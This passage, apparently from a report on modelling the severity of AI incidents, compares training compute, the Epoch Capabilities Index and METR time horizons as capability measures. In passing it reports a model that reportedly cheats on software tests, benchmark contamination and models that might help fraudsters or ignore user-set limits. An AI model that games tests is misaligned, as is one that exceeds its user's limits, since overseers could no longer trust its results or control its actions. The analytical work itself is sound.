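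Later papers mostly still defend compute thresholds but claim less for them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) justifies thresholds as an easy way to identify systems that deserve a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, find that pre-training compute now correlates less strongly with capability. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability.

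This defense of compute as a filter gives only limited support to using it as a covariate. A filter works if most of the dangerous models fall above the threshold, and regulators can then examine those models more closely. A covariate has to place every model at about the right distance from the others, and no later examination corrects wrong values.

### Missing figures

The formula is of little use without inputs. Erben and colleagues observed that of the companies with reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. There still appear to be no official public compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so outside estimates have to rely on clues such as spending, chip purchases and response speed.

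European law requires developers to calculate training compute but not to publish the result. A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, which expects it to document its assumptions and promises to keep business secrets confidential. The Commission may therefore end up with better compute data than any outside researcher. Everyone else's estimates will have the largest errors for the newest closed models, whose incidents are the most informative about current severity.

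### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, attributes this to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers began to learn how to improve performance much more through post-training, by having models attempt problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example,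 a model with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training performs no better than a newer one with $20 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

This newer model's value is almost a full unit lower on a logarithmic scale. If σ doubles with each unit, the severity model would predict an incident only about half as large for the newer model, even though the two AI models are equally capable. The error is worse if the newer model is more capable, as GPT-5 was on many tasks.

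The estimated effect on severity also depends on whether the frontier model is defined as the one with the largest training run or the one that performs best. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or by a factor of 56 over two and a half years. But most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The frontier value would therefore have risen by 1.7 units if it is taken from the largest training run, but by less than 0.5 if it is taken from the best model, so the estimated effect could differ by a factor of three or more.

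Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training would soon use a large share of the budget and further gains would again require more compute overall. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 model but appears not to have published an official compute figure to check the prediction against.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A company-wide total would include these experiments and might serve as a rough frontier value, but nobody can divide it sensibly between the models involved in individual incidents.

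### Algorithmic efficiency, distillation and inference

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, even without a change as abrupt as the one in 2024. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). On the logarithmic scale, this adds between 0.26 and 0.72 units a year, compared with 0.6 from growth in compute. An index of raw compute could therefore leave out between about a third and more than half of the progress.

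If the central estimate held until 2026, a model trained that year with 10^25 FLOP would match a 2023 model trained with about 23 times as much compute. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be about 6 or 150. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic improvements, and consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

A severity model can partly avoid the difficulty. If efficiency improves by a constant factor k each year, effective compute after t years is C × k^t, and

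log(effective compute) = log C + t × log k

The adjustment is linear in time, so including the date in the equation for σ absorbs it, and the analyst doesn't need to know k. But this only works if compute and date vary separately. Frontier compute tracks the date so closely that the data can't separate their effects, so the analyst would need compute values for the implicated models. The method also assumes that efficiency improves smoothly, which the jump in post-training contradicts.

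Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes training compute an unreliable measure of an individual model's capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how distillation can produce comparable capabilities with substantially less compute. Under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one's total. A distilled model can therefore have a much lower index value than an older model with similar abilities. Cheap distilled models are attractive for products with millions of users, so they are likely to appear in incident reports.

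Compute spent after training also affects what a system can do. A model can generate many answers and select the best, or reason for longer before replying. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements applied after pre-training can improve a system as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. That is 0.7 to 1.3 units on the logarithmic scale, enough to multiply σ by 1.6 to 2.5 in the running example. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a threshold including compute used to answer would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A model as weak as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in that compute. But incident reports rarely record how long a system reasoned, so an analyst usually can't correct for it.

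### Model size and the severity of errors

Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether more capable systems cause larger harm. Heim and Koessler expect wider use of these systems and heavier reliance on them to raise the risk from failures, and greater accuracy and robustness to lower it. They say that data are lacking to determine which effect is stronger.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how compute could produce heavy-tailed losses. It models an AI system that stays safe until a control parameter, possibly training compute, passes a critical value, after which losses jump. Under certain assumptions, the losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution. But the heavy tail depends largely on what the paper assumes about how the parameter fluctuates, and the paper has no data on incidents.

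The closest empirical evidence concerns model size, meaning the number of parameters. In the June 2026 preprint *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A language model wrote the questions, which covered eight subjects, including law, finance and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Two other language models graded each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). Three human raters also graded a sample of 519 answers from 15 of the models.

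Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes to describe how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = A − s × m

The quantity of interest is the tail slope s. Each additional point makes errors ten times rarer when the slope is 1 but only about four times rarer when it is 0.6, so a lower slope means a heavier tail. For each model, Wang chose a separate cut-off and fitted the slope above it. Wang then compared the slopes with the models' sizes using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. The comparison covers dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

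| Analysis | Dense models | Rank correlation between size and tail slope |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by language models | 14 | −0.56 |
| Graded by human raters | 11 | −0.86 |
| Graded by language models, controlling for error rate | 14 | −0.20 |
| Graded by language models, cut-off fixed at 1.5 | 14 | +0.84 |
| Graded by language models, cut-off fixed at 0.5 | 14 | +0.79 |

Wang interprets the negative correlations as a sign that larger models have heavier tails, with fewer small errors but a higher share of fabrications among those that remain. If so, a severity model might need a shape parameter ξ that rises with capability, which is the effect hardest to detect in incident data.

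The evidence for this is weak. The human ratings give the strongest correlation, but they cover only about 35 answers per model, so each slope is estimated from very few severe errors. After controlling for error rate, the correlation is small enough that it could be due to chance. The significance of the main result is also doubtful, because Wang reports a p-value of 0.006 for the correlation of −0.56 but elsewhere gives 0.037 for the same correlation and number of models. The 0.006 may be left over from an earlier version with 4,000 questions, since it would fit that version's correlation of −0.69.

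The reversal of the sign is more damaging. In Wang's full results, the fit starts at 3.0 for five of the six dense models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but for only one of the eight larger ones. The slopes of small and large models therefore mostly describe different parts of the scale, which is the same problem as comparing values of σ from different thresholds. With a cut-off of 1.5 for every model, the smaller models have the heavier tails.

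The larger models also produce fewer severe errors per question, regardless of the slopes. Wang's estimates for Google's Gemma 3 models imply that the version with 4 billion parameters gives about 63,000 answers graded 3 or higher per million questions, while the version with 27 billion gives about 5,800. Among wrong answers only, the share graded this high is about 16 percent for the small version and 1 percent for the large one.

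The grading may distort these comparisons too. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, answered 50 percent of the questions wrong, while Gemma 2 27B answered 66 percent wrong. It would be surprising if the smaller model knew more. Wang notes that the second grader often failed on answers from small models, and that only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers in the earlier version received two grades. In a pilot check, the automatic graders also rated about five times as many answers severe as a human did.

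*ERRORQUAKE* supports modeling the frequency and severity of errors separately, since Wang found many pairs of models with similar error rates but different tail slopes. Two other results suggest caution when working with incident ratings. When Wang merged the nine severity grades into five, the number of levels in the MIT tracker, the new ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and was too low for 17.

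The study can't show how real-world harm changes with training compute. Its models use between about 3 and 37 billion parameters at a time, and it excludes reasoning models and closed ones. It compares models by size, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Most importantly, its grades measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it causes. A small error in a drug dose can kill, while an invented court case does no damage if the reader checks it. Nobody has established how many deaths or dollars correspond to a point on Wang's scale.

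## Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike training compute, benchmark scores don't understate the capability of a small distilled model that performs as well as a large one. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models answer nearly everything correctly and the scores no longer separate them. The incident record already covers a longer period, so a severity model needs an index that links old benchmarks to new ones.

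### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

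where θ is the model's ability, δ the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

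The choice of questions largely explains such differences. As *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of capability. A mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, an easy test and a harder one both have a slope of 0.1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 100.

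| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken (expected: 5%) | 100 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| New | not taken (expected: 95%) | 50% | 130 |

Old scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 100. Middle scores 88 percent on the easy test, so by the formula its ability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, at 120. Middle scores 27 percent on the hard test, so its ability is 10 points below that test's difficulty, which must be 130. New scores 50 percent on the hard test, so its ability is also 130, which is 30 points higher than Old's.

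This result depends on Middle's scores. If Middle had scored 38 percent on the hard test through luck or memorized answers, the test would seem easier and New's estimated ability would fall to 125, even though New had not changed. The example also assumes the slopes are known. In practice they have to be estimated from the data too, which requires scores from several models on each test.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The method doesn't use release dates or compute. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81 percent of the variation on average, which is good for a model that reduces each AI system to one number. The abilities also correlate strongly with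 task time horizons.

Epoch AI now fits the same curve with Bayesian statistics, which gives each model an estimate and a range of plausible values. The scores draw on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 126, with a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162, with an interval from 159 to 166.

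The index has a fairly steady trend to forecast from. According to Epoch AI, the frontier value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen about half as fast before April 2024, and a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year.

The index's coverage is less satisfactory. Epoch AI's table of scores begins in February 2023, so it has no values for the systems in the earliest incident reports. The index also covers only language models, which leaves out most deepfake tools. Specialized language models can score low. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released on the same day, has an ECI of 117.

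Identifying the exact model also matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant has an ECI of 144 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 162. If an incident report mentions only "GPT-5.5", it could mean either, and the 18-point difference between them equals more than a year of progress at the frontier.

### Weighted averages and principal components

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its Intelligence Index. Version 4.3 weighted agent tests and general tests at 30 percent each, and coding and scientific reasoning at 20 percent each. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 weights its four categories equally, at 25 percent each.

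The choice of weights affects the combined score. Raschka lists category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for the model Mistral Large 4, which average 26 with equal weights. Weights of 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent would give 28.

Average scores from different sets of tests also can't be compared directly. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0. The company revised the index again in June and September 2026, partly to replace saturated benchmarks. These changes make sense for someone choosing a model today, but an analyst who combined the published scores into one series would see a large, false drop in frontier capability and would have to retest every old model to correct it.

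Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used it in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to extract a small number of abilities from standard benchmarks. A few components explained much of the variation, and within some model families they rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

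In its basic form, the technique needs a score for every model on every benchmark. It also treats a rise from 50 to 55 percent as equal to one from 90 to 95 percent. On ECI's curve with a slope of 0.1, the first is a gain of 2 points of ability and the second a gain of 7.5. ECI is therefore the better starting point for a record that spans several generations of models and tests.

### A scale without a zero

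ECI has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty in the example would leave all predicted scores the same, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues instead set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1, which puts the same two models at 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points.

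Both scales give the same σ for every model in the equation σ(x) = exp(a + bx), but the value of b differs. If σ doubles with every 14 points of ECI, about one year of frontier progress, then b is 0.05 per ECI point or 1.18 per unit on the other scale. A published value of b is therefore useless unless the analyst also states the scale.

It would be a mistake to take the logarithm of ECI, as one would with compute, because the result would depend on ECI's arbitrary zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 15 percent higher. Had it chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67 percent higher. Epoch AI intends a 10-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other quantities people care about may not be linear in ECI. A linear relationship between ECI and the logarithm of σ is therefore an assumption to test.

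Re-estimation is a bigger problem than the choice of units. Because Epoch AI fits all models together, new results for one model can change the scores of others. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI is 153.06 in one edition and 153.99 in another, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If σ doubles every 14 points, this difference changes the predicted σ by about 5 percent, which is negligible next to the uncertainty in the incident data.

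Errors in the distance between old and new models have a larger effect. Suppose an analyst finds that σ is four times as large in incidents involving GPT-5 as in incidents involving GPT-4. The models are 24 points apart at GPT-4's estimated ECI, so under the severity equation another 14 points would multiply σ by 2.3. That factor would be 1.9 if GPT-4's true ECI is at the bottom of its interval and 2.6 if it is at the top. GPT-5 lacks an interval only because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale.

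Revisions to ECI change scores unevenly, so refitting the severity model to a new edition changes its predictions as well as a and b. If a revision only shifted and stretched the scale, a and b would change but the predictions would stay the same. In either case, an analyst can't combine a value of b from one edition with ECI scores from another. It is safer to archive the edition used, refit the whole model after each revision, and repeat the fit with many plausible sets of ECI scores to see how much b varies.

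### Saturation, faulty questions and test conditions

A combined index delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. On ARC-AGI, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5 percent, and one 30 points above it should score 99.8 percent. A few badly written questions can hide a difference that small. ECI has no maximum in theory, but Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on almost everything would get no ECI value until harder tests were available. Few models do well on new tests at first, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes the method overestimate how difficult those tests are.

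Faulty questions are common even in prominent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, one of ECI's sources, contains 500 real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84 percent. If the analyst uses a curve that has a slope of 0.1 and assumes 100 percent is possible, the model's estimated capability would be only 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was.

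The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination. Ho and colleagues looked for a related bias by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about 3 ECI points or two to three months of progress, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

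This is mildly reassuring about the index as a whole. But the comparison averages over many models, so it might not reveal whether a single developer prepares its models for the tests more thoroughly than other developers do. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this, in which case the ECI scores of those models would overstate their real ability.

Models from different developers also have different strengths. In the data of Ho and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In a separate principal component analysis of almost the same data, the second component combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models. Two models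 with the same ECI may therefore differ in the kind of harm they can cause.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by giving each model four abilities instead of one. A severity model would then need four coefficients in place of b, estimated from the same small number of serious incidents.

Benchmark results depend on the model and on test conditions such as the harness, the software that passes the model its task, gives it tools and manages what it remembers. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

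If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the gap between these scores would equal about 30 ECI points, or two years of frontier progress. This estimate is imprecise because any very capable system scores close to 100 percent, and the gap would affect ECI less because ECI also includes other benchmarks. The gap still shows that capability depends on both the model and its harness. Incidents happen with whatever harness the operator chose, which may be much better or worse than the one tested. Some of ECI's data also come from outside sources that tested different models with different harnesses.

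Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. When its safety filters flag a request, Claude Fable 5 either refuses or hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product with its refusals and replacements. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on roughly 8 percent of tasks. For Fable 5's successor, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the replacement models produced about 4 percent of the output.

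The two approaches suit different incidents. A score that includes refusals describes the product that ordinary users have. If a criminal gets around the filters, the model's unfiltered ability matters instead. Mixing the two kinds of score would make a developer with strict filters look less capable than it is.

A developer's internal index can avoid some of these inconsistencies. hugobowne writes in *Epoch AI* that Anthropic has adapted the ECI method to hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, but that the results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's results could support a study of incidents involving its own models, but not a comparison with other companies.

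### Capability, reliability and misuse

Even a well-measured ability score describes only how often a model succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation-style safety engineering to define four dimensions of reliability, which it treats as independent of raw capability: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with unusual conditions, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how serious the consequences of its failures are. The paper argues that greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater reliability.

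Suppose two versions of the agent that pays invoices each handle 90 percent of invoices correctly. The first always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up 10 percent of the total, while the second fails at random. They have the same benchmark score, but the company can discover the first version's weakness in testing and have a person handle those invoices. With the second version, any payment might be wrong, and the chance of getting ten in a row right is only 35 percent.

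The benchmark also counts every failure equally, whether the agent asks for help, sends $500 to the wrong account or sends $5 million. This omission is the most serious one for modeling severity. Wang's tests of factual questions support this concern, since models with similar error rates differed in how severe their errors were.

Poor reliability is much less of an obstacle to deliberate misuse. If a hacking tool succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and failed attempts have little downside, an attacker who tries 16 times has a 99.7 percent chance of at least one success. Capability should therefore affect the severity of misuse more directly than the severity of accidents. An analyst should at least allow b to differ between misuse and accidents, because a shared value could hide a strong effect in one of them.

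Scores also leave out speed, and a faster agent can do more damage before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, with simulated task times. Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is only about a tenth higher, but it would complete about twice as many tasks per hour.

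A model's ability also doesn't show how the model tends to use it, such as whether it helps a fraudster or ignores limits that its user set. An analyst might look to safety benchmarks for a second covariate. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, many of these benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. The paper mainly warns that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

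The finding means that many safety scores would add little to a severity model that already includes ECI. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with ECI, only 19 percent of its variation is separate from capability. A useful covariate for safeguards would have to vary among models of equal capability. The paper similarly recommends that researchers empirically separate the goals of safety research from improvements in capability.

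### Indices for particular fields

Using only benchmarks from the relevant field can make an index more closely related to harm. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from a joint fit and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160.

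Epoch AI rescales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether abilities in one field have grown faster over the long run. If hacking ability had grown twice as fast as general ability since 2023, the cyber index would not show it. The indices are useful for comparing models from the same period and for spotting sudden jumps. This is another reason to use the value for the model implicated in an incident rather than the frontier value, which for a field index would mostly repeat the general trend.

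The set has no biology index. The same method could produce one from enough biology benchmarks tested on overlapping sets of models, but an analyst would still need a record of biological incidents to fit it to.

Epoch AI fitted the cyber index separately, with 34 added cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index includes almost none. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses an earlier version, with about 15, to compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A jump of this kind might matter for losses from hacking, and a general index could easily miss it.

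Epoch AI had to make some judgments about the underlying scores. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws permit the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. It reports similar results if a perfect score is set at any level from 50 percent up.

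The selection of tests also limits what the index can explain. Most of them measure how well a model builds an attack on a known flaw, and only one explicitly concerns defense, although the damage from a real attack depends on both. The index also draws on Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which consists of 405 blockchain programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic mainly measures how much simulated money a model steals. Epoch AI instead uses the percentage of programs exploited, which suits its method but discards the figure closest to severity. A model that exploits many programs holding little money would score higher than one that empties a few holding a lot.

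Epoch AI also compared Mythos Preview's release with real outcomes. Anthropic had given selected organizations access to the model so that they could find flaws in their own software. Across 21 organizations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The timing suggests that capability had a large effect.

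However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and produced four false alarms. Epoch AI is therefore uncertain about the model's advantage in finding flaws, though it is confident about the advantage in exploiting them. An analyst who had only the flaw count and the model's index value would have attributed the whole increase to capability.

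## Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours of work are easier to understand than ECI points, which have no meaning outside the index. Time horizons also look promising for modeling severity, because an AI agent that takes on longer tasks might do more damage before anyone notices a mistake.

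### How METR measures a horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the method in 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed skilled people on each task. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An AI agent then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

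The version METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes six runs per task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

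log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the agent completes a task of human length t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). At the 50 percent horizon the odds are even, so the right-hand side is zero. At the 80 percent horizon the odds are four to one, so it equals log 4, or about 1.39.

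METR's first result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is 1.39/3.4, or about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

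| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest gain in reliability requires a much shorter task. Extrapolating the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR explains that measuring that horizon directly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a company that lets an agent make payments cares more about the 99 percent horizon than the 50 percent one.

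*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the curve, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in each minute of a task. The 80 percent horizon would then be 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27. One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An agent's failures are therefore more predictable than a 50 percent success rate suggests.

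### Growth since 2019

METR (2026) published the first five estimates below when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
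| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval from 107 to 161), and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

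The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's previous set of 170 tasks and is 131 days with the new set. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes, which widened the gap between them from 4.7 to 5.9 doublings. Fitting a severity model to the same incidents involving GPT-4 and GPT-5 would therefore give a value of b about a fifth smaller with the new figures.

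METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on reporting by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with the earlier series, because GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, and a rise from 3.6 to 40 hours in that time is a doubling every 3.7 months. However, Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, so the work-week figure is much less certain than GPT-4's figure of a few minutes.

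### Hours or doublings

An analyst can use either the horizon H or its logarithm as the covariate. Suppose the scale parameter σ doubled while the frontier horizon rose from 1 to 4 hours, and the analyst wants to predict σ at 40 hours:

Using log₂(H): 4 to 40 hours is 3.3 doublings, so σ grows by a factor of 2^(3.3/2) ≈ 3.2

Using H: 4 to 40 hours is 36 more hours, so σ grows by a factor of 2^(36/3) = 4,096

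Both versions fit the past rise equally well. If σ was $1 million at 4 hours, then at 40 hours it would be about $3.2 million in the first version and about $4.1 billion in the second. In the second version, σ doubles with every three hours added to the horizon. Once the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, adding three hours takes less than two weeks.

The logarithmic version is also the better match for the idea that damage builds up during long tasks. It has the same form as the equation for training compute:

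σ(H) = σ₀ × (H/H₀)^γ

where σ₀ is the scale at some reference horizon H₀. If damage is proportional to the length of the task, γ is 1 and σ doubles whenever the horizon does. In the example above, γ is 0.5. Raw hours would make sense only if damage compounded, as when malicious software infects a fixed percentage more machines every hour. Even then, the relevant hours would be those the software had been running, not the hours a person would have needed to write it.

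On the logarithmic scale, the horizon also lines up with ECI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. If σ doubles with every 14 ECI points, as assumed earlier, each doubling of the horizon multiplies σ by about 1.28. The choice of trend then has a large effect on a two-year forecast:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in σ over two years |
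|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.5 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 4.0 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 7.6 times |

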